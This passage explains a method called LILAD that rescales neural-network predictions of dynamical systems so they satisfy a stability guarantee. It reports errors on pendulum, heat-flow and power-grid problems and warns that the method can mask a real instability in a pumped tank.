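A suitable scaling factor γ always exists, because V is zero at the target and shrinking the prediction far enough brings V down. Suppose V = x², β = 0.9 and the network predicts that x will grow by 20%. The correction sets γ to 0.79, so the corrected prediction is that x will fall by 5%. The method repeats the calculation for every state, so the guarantee holds even for data unlike the training data. The correction is similar to projection, but it acts on the model's output instead of its parameters.

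On a simulated pendulum, the model with the guarantee had an average prediction error of 0.004, compared with 0.018 for an in-context model without it. On a heat-flow problem with 100 variables, where the plain model's predictions could diverge, the error was 0.060 with the guarantee and 6.354 without it. On a network of small power grids, the two models had equal average errors.

All these systems were stable, and the method assumes that the real system is too. The correction prevents a model from predicting a runaway that will not happen, but it cannot stabilise a plant and would hide a real instability. With a worn pump and a gain of 10, the tank's oscillation grows, but LILAD would still predict that it dies away, so an engineer relying on that prediction would not lower the gain.
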